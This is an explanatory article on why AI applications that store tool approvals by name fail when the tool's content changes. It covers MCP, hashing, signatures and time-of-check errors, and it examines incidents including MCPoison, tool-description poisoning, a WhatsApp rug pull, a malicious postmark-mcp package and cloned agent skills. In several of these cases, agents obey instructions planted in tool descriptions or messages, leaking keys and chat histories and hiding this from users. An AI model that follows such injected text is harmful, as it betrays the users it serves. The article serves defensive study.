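# Trusting tools by name: why an approval fails when the content changes

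## Names, hashes, signatures and the tools AI agents call

AI applications act through tools, which are programs that a language model can call to look something up or change something, such as a file or a calendar entry. Many applications ask the user before running a tool, and many save the answer for next time. Suppose a user installs a tool named "weather", reads that it fetches forecasts and clicks "always allow". The application records that "weather" may run. A week later, the tool's publisher, or somebody who has taken over the publisher's account, replaces the code but keeps the name. The application looks up "weather" in its records, finds the permission and runs code that the user has never seen.

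The recorded decision is an approval. A label identifies a piece of software but is not computed from its content. The word "weather" is a label, as are version tags, file paths and web addresses. An approval's binding is its link to whatever the application compares when the tool comes up again. Here the application compared a name, and someone other than the user controlled which code that name led to.

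### From a name to bytes

Before a computer can run a program by name, software has to use the name to get the bytes that make up the program file. Programmers call this step resolution.

The user's machine often looks up a tool by name in a registry, a public catalogue such as npm, which holds JavaScript packages. The machine sends the package name, perhaps with a version number, and the registry returns whatever the publisher has filed under it. Without a version number, the registry normally returns the release the publisher has marked as the latest. If the tool is identified by a file path instead, the operating system opens whichever file is at that path at that moment, and any program with permission to write there can replace the file.

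Fetching content from a web address takes two steps. The domain name system (DNS) turns the domain into a numeric network address, and the machine at that address sends back the content. The domain's owner can change both the network address and the content. The Model Context Protocol is the common standard by which AI applications find and call tools, and its guide, *Security Best Practices*, warns of an attack that exploits the DNS step. An attacker's domain resolves to a harmless address while a program is checking it, but the same domain resolves to a machine inside a private network when the program makes its real request.

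The content behind a label can change by design, in large part so that a publisher can fix a bug and every user receives the fix without having to learn a new name.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called the digest or content hash, from a sequence of bytes. It uses no secret, so anyone who has the same bytes gets the same digest. A common choice is SHA-256, defined in full in the *Secure Hash Standard* (2002) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SHA-256 accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. It pads the message, splits it into 512-bit blocks and uses each block in turn to update eight 32-bit words. The final eight words form the digest.

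Implementers test their programs against published examples. The page *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* gives this digest for the three letters "abc":

`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

The 2002 standard itself gives this one for the letter "a" repeated a million times:

`cdc76e5c 9914fb92 81a1c7e2 84d73e67 f1809a48 a497200e 046d39cc c7112cd0`

A digest is 256 bits long whether the input is three letters or a million. There are far more possible messages than 256-bit values, so some different messages must share a digest, which is called a collision. The function's usefulness depends on nobody being able to find one.

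Cryptographers distinguish two forms of this difficulty. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. An attacker who wants to replace a program that a user has already approved must find such an input, which would take around 2^256 attempts by plain guessing. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. It protects against an attacker who writes a harmless program and a harmful one together, submits the harmless one for approval and delivers the other later. Finding a collision is easier because the attacker can choose both inputs. In a birthday attack, the attacker hashes many candidates until any two match, which NIST estimates takes about 2^(n/2) hash computations for a digest of n bits.

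For SHA-256 that comes to 2^128, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38 computations. A billion machines that each computed a billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years. So when a digest stored last month equals the digest of today's file, either the bytes are the same or somebody has done the infeasible, and software ignores the second possibility. That is the sense in which equal digests mean equal bytes in practice. (Whether the bytes were any good to begin with is a separate matter, as is anything the program downloads once it is running.)

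### Signatures and certificates

A digest helps only if the user has the correct one to compare against. Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest listed beside it too. A digital signature deals with this by tying the digest to a key.

The publisher generates two related numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out. To sign a program, the publisher's software computes the program's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The user's machine computes the digest of the file it received, then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest. If anyone has altered the file, the digest differs and the test fails. A signature is therefore a key holder's statement about a digest. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, an early edition of the hash standard, listed software distribution among the uses for hashing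 and signing together to assure both the data's integrity and its origin.

An approval bound to a digest covers one set of bytes, while one bound to a publisher's key covers everything the key holder signs from then on, including new versions of the tool.

A public key is only a long number, so the user also needs a way to tell whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named company or to whoever controls a given domain. The user's machine can check the authority's signature because the operating system or browser came with the authority's own public key. A browser makes this kind of check before it shows that a connection to a site is secure. A certificate only establishes whose key it is, so harmful code can still carry a valid signature from a properly certified key.

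### How an AI application calls a tool

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it has since become the usual way to connect language models to outside software, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the AI application that connects to a server. The current specification dates from July 28, 2026, and the next is due on March 30, 2027, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, *Posts*).

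Before July, a client and a server began with a handshake and then maintained a session. The project dropped both in the new revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A client can first ask the server what it supports, or it can connect simply by sending its first useful request.

That request is normally `tools/list`, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, is a weather tool. Its name is `get_weather`, and its description reads "Get current weather information for a location". Its input schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments, specifies one piece of text, a city name or zip code.

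The application gives the language model these definitions along with the user's request. They are the model's only information about the tool. If the user has asked about New York, the model picks `get_weather` based on its name and description and fills in the location. The application then shows the user the proposed call, and the user approves it. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server runs its code and returns a line of text (72°F and partly cloudy in the example), which the client passes to the model.

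The call identifies the tool by name. The example contains no digest of the definition the model read or of the code the server will run. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that tool names be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the name a server gives for itself does not reliably distinguish them.

The Model Context Protocol specification is stricter about consent in its general safety principles than in its chapter on tools. The principles treat tools as arbitrary code execution and require applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them. The chapter on tools says only that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, which in standards of this kind marks a recommendation rather than an obligation ("MUST"). The chapter leaves the form of the interaction to each application, so one can ask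 before every call while another stores "always allow" under the tool's name, as with the weather tool above.

### Local and remote servers

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to carry these messages, one for each of two places where the code can run.

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The client starts it with a command from a settings file and exchanges lines of text with it, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes in detail. The command might be `npx weather-server`, which tells npx to find the npm package with that name, download it if the machine has no copy, and run it. Unless the server is sandboxed, it has the same privileges as the client and can read the same files. For this reason, the security guide requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command, untruncated, and get explicit approval before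 running it. But the user sees only a command containing a package name that npx has not yet resolved. If the server crashes, the specification advises the client to restart it, and the restart may run whatever the command resolves to by then.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client sends web requests to it at a single address. The user's machine receives the tool definitions and results but never the code, so the user has no program file to hash. If the connection is encrypted in the usual way, a certificate confirms that the client has reached whoever controls the domain. The operator can still install new code at any time without changing the address.

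For both kinds, Shen and colleagues reported in March 2026 that MCP had no mandatory cryptographic check on a server's identity or the integrity of its content. Trust rested on a label, either the server's web address or its local path. The project's July changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists several tighter rules on login credentials but no integrity check on tools.

### What the specification requires when tools change

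A tool definition may carry annotations, which are optional hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it is read-only or destructive. Applications use these hints to decide when to ask the user, so a tool marked read-only may run without a prompt while one marked destructive triggers a warning. But the server's author writes the annotations, so the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool can be marked read-only and still delete the user's files, as a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) points out. The protocol leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and draw no finer distinctions, so the decision to install a server also covers every hint it sends later.

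The specification also provides for changes to a server's list of tools, which can happen for ordinary reasons, such as a server offering more tools once the user has logged in. A server that has declared the `listChanged` capability SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed to such notices when its list changes. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any kind of notice that a client has not requested, so a client that never subscribes never receives one. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to send `tools/list` again and read the new definitions.

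A client can also check for changes by requesting the tool list again on its own schedule. Every list now includes how long the client may treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Either way, the client may have both an old list and a new one, but the chapter on tools does not require it to compare them, show the user any difference, or ask for approval again. If the operator rewrites the code behind `get_weather` without changing its definition, the list stays the same and the rule on notices does not apply.

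Even when notices arrive, applications have not always acted on them. Users of the code editor Cursor complained in a forum thread, *MCP*, that it failed to act on notices received mid-session. Other developers have done more than the specification requires. The security firm Trail of Bits (*Model Context Protocol*) distributes a wrapper that sits between client and server, records the server's configuration on first use and holds back later changes until a person approves them. The protocol does not include this form of pinning, so anyone who wants it has to add it.

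## The argument: why checking a name says nothing about changed content

An approval stored under a tool's name can fail even when every part of the application works as designed. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A reviewer judged certain content acceptable.
2. The record of that judgement keeps only the label.
3. Later checks compare only the label.
4. Someone can change what the label delivers.

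If all four hold, a later check can pass for content that nobody has reviewed. This can happen even if no one bypasses the check, because the application compares "weather" with "weather" and correctly finds them equal.

Probability makes the point exact. At any launch, the content behind the name either is what the reviewer read or has changed. How much a match tells the user depends on how likely a match is in each case:

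`P(match | unchanged) / P(match | changed)`

Changing a tool's content doesn't change its name, so the probability of a match is 1 whether or not the content has changed, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the tool has changed after seeing a match are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A user who thought there was a 2% chance that the tool had changed should still think so after the name matches. If the application compares SHA-256 digests instead, the probability that changed content will match drops to about 2^-256, so a match makes it almost certain that the content is unchanged. Checking the name does still keep out tools with other names.

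### What the reviewer approved

The first premise assumes a review that often doesn't happen, and without one the conclusion holds from the first launch. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source MCP applications and agent toolkits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. They also estimated, from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation.

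Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. They calculate that this would fall to 5.4% if applications asked for approval for every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. That would be a large gain if tool authors annotated honestly, but a dishonest author could avoid the approval request with a false annotation.

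Older systems have a similar problem. An application whitelist names the programs that may run on a machine, and software blocks the rest. An organisation can build one by scanning a machine and recording what it finds. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) warn in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (NIST SP 800-167) that this machine should be freshly built and never used, because scanning any other machine may put malware on the list.

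A user may also object that they never meant to judge the content, and clicked "always allow" because they trust the company that makes the tool and expect it to publish new versions. If the approval covers the publisher, it also covers the publisher's next release. But then the record should identify the publisher by something other people cannot easily take over, such as a signing key, rather than by the word "weather". Sedgewick and colleagues add that trusting a publisher means trusting all its applications, which may be more than the organisation wanted. It also means allowing the publisher's old versions, including ones with known security holes.

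### What the application compares

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the application. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes a system for collecting reports of threats to MCP, attributes the weakness to the protocol's lack of pinning, which lets a server pass an audit and later behave entirely differently. Shen and colleagues reported that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. The code editor Cursor once kept applying an approval after the command behind it had changed. But for people who use Trail of Bits' wrapper, the third premise is false for the server's configuration, because the wrapper compares the configuration itself.

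Some registries forbid publishers to replace a published version. This makes the fourth premise false for a label such as "weather 1.4.2", if the registry enforces its rule and the record includes the version number. The rule does not protect an approval for plain "weather", which also applies to version 1.4.3 when the publisher releases it. The user also has to trust everyone who could change which bytes the name retrieves. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out who those people are for ordinary files.

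### Time of check to time of use

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied programs that refer to a file by name more than once while the file behind the name changes. Their main example is a Unix program that runs with the administrator's rights but saves a file for an ordinary user. The program first checks with the operating system that the user may write to `/tmp/X`, then opens `/tmp/X` and writes to it. After the check but before the program opens the file, an attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and gives the same name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, which the user had no right to alter, because it checked permission on a different file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

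This is generally called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. A program checks that something has a certain property, then acts as though the property still holds when it no longer does. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it in much the same way. MITRE also has a separate entry for the underlying habit of using a constant name that "can resolve to a different object over time".

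Bishop and Dilger give two conditions that an attacker needs to exploit such a flaw. Time must pass between the check and the action that relies on it, and the attacker must be able to change something relevant during that time. Software that saves approvals meets the first condition by design. The interval in xterm was a fraction of a second, whereas an "always allow" approval may last for years.

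For the second condition, they prove a simple rule about file paths. Write w(x) for the statement that some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval. Then for a file f inside folders d1 and d2:

`w(d1/d2/f) = w(d1) or w(d2) or w(f)`

An attacker can change what a package name delivers by compromising any one of three things: the publisher's account, the registry, or the setting that tells the user's machine which registry to use. A registry's ban on replacing versions guards against changes made through the publisher's account, but not through the other two.

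Bishop and Dilger also distinguish two ways for the object to change. The name may come to refer to a different file, or somebody may alter the contents of the same file. Unix programs can avoid the first by opening the file once and then using a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to the open file even if the name later changes. A descriptor doesn't protect against changes to the file's contents, which are what matter when a program is about to be run. A digest catches both kinds of change, as long as the software hashes the same bytes that it runs. If it hashes the file, closes it and opens it again by name, an attacker can change the file or redirect the name in between. MITRE's entry includes a case in which attackers could install untrusted browser add-ons by replacing a file between verification and execution.

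Much of MITRE's advice on these errors is of little use for saved approvals. One suggestion is to shorten the time between check and use, but people save approvals so that they won't have to check again. Another is to lock the resource before checking it, so that it cannot change until after use. Pinning a digest has nearly the same effect. The publisher can still change the tool, but the application will not run the changed copy under the old approval.

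AI agents make the same kind of error within a single task. An agent may read a configuration file, approve it, and use it a few steps later, after someone has replaced it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to study this problem. They tried rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of what the agent had checked, and fusing tools so that check and use happen in one call. Together, the three methods reduced vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, found only two papers on the problem: *Mind the Gap* and one on browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

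### A good record and an attacker

The remaining objection is that most changes are harmless. Publishers mostly fix bugs, and a user who accepts every update will usually be fine. This is a good reason to accept updates from a careful publisher, but the evidence that its updates are harmless comes from its past conduct, which can mislead.

Suppose an application has launched the tool named "weather" 10,000 times in 100 days. In 9,999 launches, the application ran the content that the reviewer had read. In the other, it ran an unfinished version that the publisher had uploaded by mistake and withdrew minutes later. The user concludes that a launch has a 0.01% chance of running something unreviewed. Meanwhile, an attacker has stolen the publisher's password. The attacker waits until the user's company gives its AI assistant access to the payroll, and then replaces the tool's code.

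From then on, every launch runs the attacker's code. If nobody notices for three days, the name will have matched on all 10,300 launches, and 9,999 of them, or about 97%, will have been good, but none of the launches in those three days will have been.

The first 10,000 launches are a fair sample of launches while an honest publisher controls the name. None of them happened while an attacker controlled it, so we can't use them to estimate what happens when one does. If a is the chance that an attacker controls the name at a given launch, the chance of getting the reviewed content is 0.9999 × (1 − a). A long clean record is some evidence that a has been low, but it is poor evidence about the day the payroll arrives, because the attacker chose that day for its value.

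### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into a similar problem with money. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Charles Goodhart recalls estimating, at the Bank of England, how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable in 1970, and the Bank used it to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, though it held up for a narrower measure. Goodhart thinks the new policy had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest. He also noticed that in most developed countries during those years, the relationship almost always broke down most for the measure the central bank preferred.

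Goodhart stated this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at Australia's central bank. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

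Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity may be statistically sound and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the invented example, the regularity depended on the publisher having sole control of its account.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which relying on a proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

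- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. A company that installs the ten most downloaded tools will get some that are popular for reasons unrelated to quality.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
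- **Causal.** The person relying on the proxy breaks the relationship by their own action. An administrator who renames an unreviewed tool "weather" so that the launcher will stop asking has done this.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

They divide the adversarial variant further. In adversarial misalignment, the other party already has its own aims and acts on its knowledge of the proxy. In a cobra effect, the person in charge creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A company would risk a cobra effect if new tools had to wait a month for review while tools with approved names ran immediately, because developers would have a reason to put new features into already approved tools.

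The theft of the "weather" account is a case of adversarial misalignment. The analogy with Goodhart's law is good here because, as with Goodhart's broad money, the indicator people rely on comes under pressure. The attacker wants that name because the application checks it. If the application compared digests, the stolen password would not get new code past the check. Attackers had the same reason to move version tags to malicious code in trivy-action, a security-scanning step that many projects run automatically.

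The label "adversarial" identifies who breaks the relationship but not how. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the category is too broad to be of much use. The objection has some force here, because the attacker's change to "weather" works the same way as the administrator's renaming of a tool. Both put an approved name on unreviewed content. Their motives differ, which matters for estimating how often and when this will happen.

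Later mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, apply only loosely to names, because they concern a measure that somebody pushes ever higher, whereas a name either matches or does not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a long tail), pushing the measure higher can actively harm the goal. Software has something like that distribution, with thousands of harmless updates and an occasional disaster.

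Goodhart's law fits an honest update badly, because nobody has put pressure on the measure. Suppose the publisher of "weather" adds a feature that sends the user's location to a forecasting company. The publisher already has the approved name and may not know that anyone keeps a list. The reviewer's judgement is now out of date, but the application still acts on it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, whose definition doesn't require an attacker. The stolen account is another example. The time-of-check account therefore covers every case in which a tool's content changes while its approval stands. Goodhart's law adds that, in some of these cases, a tool's good record may attract someone who misuses it.

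### Path, name, publisher and hash

NIST's guide compares the properties of a file that a whitelist can use, and the differences are easiest to see side by side.

| The list records | A match establishes that | What can change without breaking the match | When the list needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | the file is in an approved folder | any file in the folder | seldom |
| File name | the file has an approved name | everything in the file | seldom |
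| Publisher | the publisher's key signed the file | anything the publisher signs, including a return to an old version | for a new publisher or a new key |
| Content hash | the bytes are the ones on the list | the file's name, location and signature | after every patch |

Sedgewick and colleagues say nobody should rely on a file name alone, since an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. They also rate a path as very weak unless strict controls let only authorised administrators add or modify files in the folder. Such controls make the path a stronger attribute, which agrees with Bishop and Dilger's second condition, that a label is safe to check if no untrusted person can change what it refers to. File size adds little, because attackers can pad a malicious file to the right length.

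The guide finds that using publisher and hash together generally gives the most accurate control. In the procedure it describes, the organisation checks a patch's signature to confirm that the patch is legitimate, then adds the new hash to the list. It also has to delete the hashes of old versions with known holes, because those hashes still match the unsafe files. A missing hash can stop a patched program from running, so many products let an administrator name trusted updaters, programs whose changes are added to the list automatically. This is convenient, but it gives the decision about what may run back to whoever controls the updater.

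### Three different failures

"The tool changed" can describe three different events.

**Another party can use the same name.** Two MCP servers may both offer a tool called `search`, or an attacker may redirect a server's address to their own machine, which Shen and colleagues list as one form of rug pull. MITRE's *CWE-706* describes the general weakness as a name that resolves to something outside the intended sphere of control. Checking the publisher's signature catches this unless the other party has stolen the publisher's key.

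**The same party can deliver different content.** The change may be an honest update, a backdoor added to the code or a new tool description swapped in after an audit. The signature is valid in all these cases, so only comparing the content itself will reveal the change. Shen and colleagues also describe servers that gradually turn a harmless tool into a harmful one through small changes, none of them alarming. Each change alters the digest, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may approve them all. The reviewer would do better to compare each new version with the last one that somebody examined in full.

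An approved program can behave differently even when its file has not changed. If a library that it loads becomes malicious, the program's hash still matches. The same problem arises with scripts, which are text files of instructions that a general-purpose program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. Some whitelisting products can only allow or block a whole class of scripts, and Sedgewick and colleagues note that they generally do so by allowing or blocking the interpreter. Once an organisation approves the interpreter's hash under such a product, the interpreter will run any script it is given, including one that deletes the user's files. Most whitelisting products also examine only files in storage, so an attacker can alter a program in memory after it has started without changing the approved file.

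## AI agents' tools approved once and changed later

In the summer of 2025, Cursor met all four premises. A user approved an MCP server's settings, Cursor kept only the server's name, later checks compared only that name, and anyone who could edit the project could change the rest of the settings. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) described the flaw for the security firm Check Point, which nicknamed it MCPoison. Their title, *CVE-2025-54136*, is the flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

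### The MCPoison flaw

A Cursor project can contain a settings file that lists the MCP servers its developers use. Each entry has a name, the command that starts the server and any arguments for that command. Teams often keep this file in the project's shared repository so that everyone gets the same tools. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore also change the commands.

In Check Point's example, an entry named `test1` at first contained a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text. When a colleague opened the project, Cursor read the file, found an unapproved server and asked whether to allow it, and even a careful user had no reason to refuse.

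Cursor recorded the approval under the name `test1`, without the command or its arguments. The attacker then changed the command in the entry, kept the name and saved the change to the repository. Once the colleague's copy had synchronised, Cursor ran the new command without a prompt, because it checked only that the name `test1` had been approved. Check Point's researchers chose a command that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran it again every time the colleague opened the project, so one approval of a harmless entry gave them lasting access.

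An attacker needs either write access to a repository branch the user works on or a way to write files on the user's machine to exploit the flaw, according to MITRE's CVE entry, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Someone who can already write files on the user's machine can usually do harm without using Cursor, so the shared repository is the case that matters. The entry rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessment to such entries, recorded no exploitation as of August 4, 2025.

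The same entry classes the flaw as command injection, which normally means that a program mishandles special characters in a command. That label fits poorly because Cursor ran the command exactly as the file gave it. The flaw was that Cursor relied on an old check, which makes it a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor's developers fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29; versions up to 1.2.4 have the flaw. The release notes did not specifically mention the fix, so Check Point tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered the approval prompt again. An extra space rarely changes what a command does, so a prompt about one is seldom useful. But the rule is simple, and Cursor does not have to judge which edits are dangerous.

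The repair covers the text of the entry but not the code that a command such as `npx weather-server` downloads.

### Is it a flaw at all?

Other companies have reviewed similar behaviour in their own products and declined to call it a vulnerability. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stored its approved project servers as a plain list of names. Version 2.1.63 also replaced punctuation with underscores before comparing names, so an approval for `data-tool` would also have covered `data.tool`. Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a project is trusting the ongoing integrity of its files.

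The security firm Mindgard got similar answers when it reported the problem in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in February 2026. All three companies closed the reports, and Google marked the one it received as intended behaviour. OpenAI's reviewer worried that asking again after each change would wear users down. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* replies that these files seldom change once a project is set up, so the prompts would be rare. It adds that Codex already computed a fingerprint of the project's settings but didn't use it to cancel old approvals.

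The companies' position is consistent in treating the approval as covering anyone allowed to write to the folder, much as an approval can cover a publisher. For a project with one developer, that may be what the user meant. In a shared project, the approval is only as reliable as the least careful person with write access, including people who join years later. Mindgard complains that users do not learn this from the dialog, where they approve a folder whose current contents they can see.

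The companies also expect developers to review changes before accepting them into a project. Review is a safeguard, but the reviewer has to notice a one-word edit to a settings file among the other changes and know that it can start a different program on every colleague's machine.

### Rewriting the description

The attacks described so far required changing a command, but with AI agents, changing a sentence in a tool's description can be enough, because the model reads the description and tends to follow any instructions in it.

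In *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack using a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor's agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full argument, so the user could not see that it contained a stolen key. Invariant Labs called this tool poisoning. It used the term rug pull for the delayed version, in which the server changes a harmless description after the user approves it.

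Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a rug pull. The agent was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a server belonging to the attacker. The attacker's server offered a single tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`, described as returning a random fact. The user read that description and approved the tool.

The second time the attacker's server started, it sent a new description under the old name. The new description contained instructions for the model to send any WhatsApp message to a different phone number and include the user's earlier messages. The application did not tell the user about the change. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, it sent the chat history to the attacker.

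The WhatsApp server's code, name and tool definitions had not changed since the user approved it. The agent never had to call `get_fact_of_the_day` either, because the tool's description influenced the model as soon as the model read it. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the model would still have read the description, and the agent did the harm with a WhatsApp tool that the user had good reason to trust.

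Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message, so the user had one more chance to stop it. The dialog showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like a one-word message, "Hi". The rest of the text was out of sight to the right, in a box with no visible scrollbar.

An application that stored a digest of every tool definition, as Invariant Labs recommends, would have caught the switch. It would have had to check the definitions from every connected server, because a digest of the WhatsApp tool's definition alone would still have matched. The model processes all the definitions as one body of text, so a user who approves one tool is also relying on the descriptions of all the others.

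The digest must also cover the whole definition. Shen and colleagues point out that the input schema can include a description of each argument, and that the model reads those too. If the main description were pinned, an attacker could move the instruction to one of those descriptions.

Pinning definitions cannot catch an attack that arrives in a tool's results, because no approved definition changes. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in a second experiment. The researchers removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack needed more careful wording, perhaps because training teaches models to give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

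On August 10, 2026, sixteen months after the demonstration, someone attempted a rug pull on strangers. A GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's files, to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. According to *Deadbugz*, a Pillar Security report (Fogel, 2026), 17 of the requests would have added a remote MCP server called `productivity-suite` to a project's settings. The server offered tools to format and summarise text. After a client's third tool call, it began sending definitions containing instructions for the model to look for passwords and access keys and hide this from the user.

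A quick inspection would miss the delayed switch, because a reviewer who tries each of the two tools once makes only two calls, too few to trigger it. A digest of the server's code would also miss it, because the program contained the harmful text and the counter from the start and its bytes did not change. The switch changed only the tool definitions the server sent and its prompts, which are ready-made texts that a server can offer alongside its tools. A client that compared both with the approved copies would have detected the change. When Pillar reviewed the 23 requests, the project owners had closed 19 without merging them, and four were still open.

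### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a malicious update reached users through an npm package called `postmark-mcp`. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. Somebody else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name.

The security firm Koi, which discovered the attack, counted 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. When an agent asked the tool to send a password reset or an invoice, the tool sent it and correctly reported success. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

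The publisher uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. If those dates are right, the package was legitimate for only two days, much less than the months that Koi describes as possible for such a tool. The 15 good versions may still have made the package look established, since a long list of releases can suggest that a package has been around for a long time.

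Koi's estimate of the damage is also rough, and Koi calls it a guess. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gave 300. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the publisher would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, including any downloads of the harmless versions, and a download does not show that anybody used the tool.

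The package's name suggested that it came from Postmark, though Postmark says it had no involvement. The name also gave no sign that version 1.0.16 differed from the 15 good versions before it. Checking the publisher could have revealed the first problem on the first day, but not the second, because the same account published all 16 versions.

Cursor's fix would not have helped anyone whose settings file named the package without a version, because the entry stayed the same. Comparing tool definitions would not have helped either if, as Koi reports, the hidden copy was the only change. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 or its digest would have kept the harmless code.

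The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it. On those machines, the package could remain approved and continue its hidden copying.

### Cloned skills

Agents also take instructions from skills, which are folders of written guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when they are relevant to a task. In July 2026, an attacker distributed altered copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, through the public directory skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from public records.

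On July 2, the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to Paperclip's and copied the whole project. The copied skills appeared in the directory by July 5, still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs. On July 11, when the skills were eighth on the directory's trending list, the attacker added a setup document to seven places in the project, with instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it as part of the normal installation. The program collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys.

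Everything a user of the directory might have relied on stayed the same on July 11, including the skill's name, publisher and install count. The count had started to grow while the files were harmless, and users could still take it as a recommendation after the files changed. Zenity Labs describes this as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem in the marketplace itself.

The main file of each skill described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup document, which the agent was to open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Several skills sent the agent to another skill that led to this document. A reviewer who read only the main file could have missed the command, and an approval tied to the digest of that file alone would not have covered the setup document either. A digest of the whole folder would have changed on July 11, but it would not have covered the program on the attacker's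 server, which the attacker could replace at any time.

By August 2, when the directory's operator, Vercel, and GitHub removed the skills, the counters had passed 1.7 million installs. This total combines several skills that people often installed together, does not count unique users, and includes installs made while the skills were still harmless, so it does not measure the number of victims. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

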